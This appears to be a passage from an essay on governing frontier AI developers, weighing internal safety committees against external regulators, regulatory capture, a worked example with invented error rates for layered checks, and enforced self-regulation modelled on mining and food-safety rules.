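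Specialists in AI policy seem to worry more that companies will escape regulation than that they will use it against competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy, though the interviews took place in early 2024.

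The experts most often mentioned influence over which issues officials consider (15 interviews). They also mentioned advocacy (13), influence over academics (10), and control of the information officials receive (9). The sample is small, but it suggests that a ban on gifts or on hiring former officials would leave some of the main channels of influence open.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a later study that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events. But counting methods of influence doesn't show how often they worked. Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only if industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest.

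According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials then have to learn about the technology from companies with an interest in the rules. An internal committee is in an even weaker position, because nearly all its information comes from one company. Its members may also be appointed by the people whose plans they review.

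The president may also press a regulator to do a favour for a donor, and the regulator's officials may hope for a job in the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central regulator would also attract groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, health care companies and the media. In recent decades, by contrast, technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. An internal committee is less exposed to groups outside the industry.

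A captured regulator leaves every developer unchecked, while a captured committee affects only its own company. But competition puts pressure on every company's committee, so they could easily all become more lenient at the same time.

Because the committee and the regulator face different pressures, a company that has won over its committee may still have to persuade the regulator. This is a good reason to have both, provided they decide separately.

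### How much a second check helps

Nobody has measured how often an AI safety committee or regulator approves an unsafe model, so this example uses invented numbers to show how important separate judgments are. Suppose a committee working alone misses 30% of unsafe releases and a regulator working alone misses 20%.

If their errors are independent, both miss only 6% (30% of 20%). The results are worse if either body relies on the other.

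| Arrangement | Unsafe releases that get through |
|---|---|
| Committee alone | 30% |
| Regulator alone | 20% |
| Both, with independent errors | 6% |
| The committee relaxes and misses 50%; the regulator still judges independently | 10% |
| The regulator leans on the committee's file and catches only a quarter of what it missed | 22.5% |
| The committee relaxes and the regulator leans on its file | 37.5% |

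A regulator that relies on the committee's file approves 22.5% of unsafe models, compared with 20% without a committee. With these numbers, the committee lowers that share only if the regulator catches more than a third of the committee's mistakes.

Two checks also stop more safe models than one. If the committee wrongly refuses 5% of safe models and the regulator wrongly refuses 10%, together they refuse 14.5%, because only 85.5% (95% of 90%) pass both. If ten out of 100 models are unsafe, the regulator alone would let through two of them and refuse nine safe ones. Adding an independent committee would reduce unsafe releases to 0.6 on average, but raise wrongful refusals to about 13.

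In this example, the committee holds back roughly three safe models for each extra unsafe one it stops. That may be worthwhile if a refusal means a few weeks of further tests and a mistaken approval puts a dangerous model's weights on the internet, but it would not be if the developer had to abandon the safe models.

The committee's and the regulator's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If both rely on the hypothetical developer's score of nine out of twenty, neither will learn that the test was too short. The regulator could reduce this problem by rerunning some tests before it reads the committee's reasons for approval.

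### Company rules under public supervision

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed combining the two designs in what they called enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own rules, and a regulator would approve them or send them back. The company would pay for an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. The regulator would audit the group and do some inspections itself. Breaking an approved rule would be a legal offence.

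California already punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, but it doesn't approve the frameworks first. If it did, the hypothetical developer would need a regulator's approval to raise its limit from ten networks to twelve the day before a release.

American coal mine operators write plans for supporting their mine roofs and submit them for government approval. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Officials said that most plans took a couple of days of staff time to approve, though an innovative plan for controlling dust could take up to 30.

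If each review took 30 days, two full-time officials could review the frameworks of ten AI developers in a year. Reviews would probably take longer, because engineers understand falling roofs much better than anyone understands catastrophic risks from AI.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that nobody can guarantee a compliance group's independence, because executives who couldn't dismiss its members could still cut its travel or give it poor offices. They suggest that compliance directors report to the chief executive or a board committee, and that companies explain any dismissal to the regulator. A safety committee's part-time directors may be more useful protecting full-time investigators in this way than interpreting test results themselves.

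Coglianese and Lazer study a broader approach, management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal. For example, food companies must identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer find this approach most promising when companies differ widely and the government can't easily measure the results it cares about. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, since developers keep changing their models and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe.

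Requiring companies to plan is sometimes enough to get them to act. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but doesn't make them carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified, and these projects often saved them money. An AI developer has less to gain from delaying a profitable model, so a regulator would have to check both the plan and whether the developer followed it.

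Checking only whether a company follows its plan can backfire, because a company that must carry out whatever its planning recommends has a reason to plan less or hide what it finds. California's law carries that risk.

A regulator can't judge a plan if all the evidence comes from the company. The Agriculture Department partly solved this problem by testing meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* as well as reviewing each plant's plan. An AI regulator could similarly run a few attacks of its own on simulated networks, with enough time for each.
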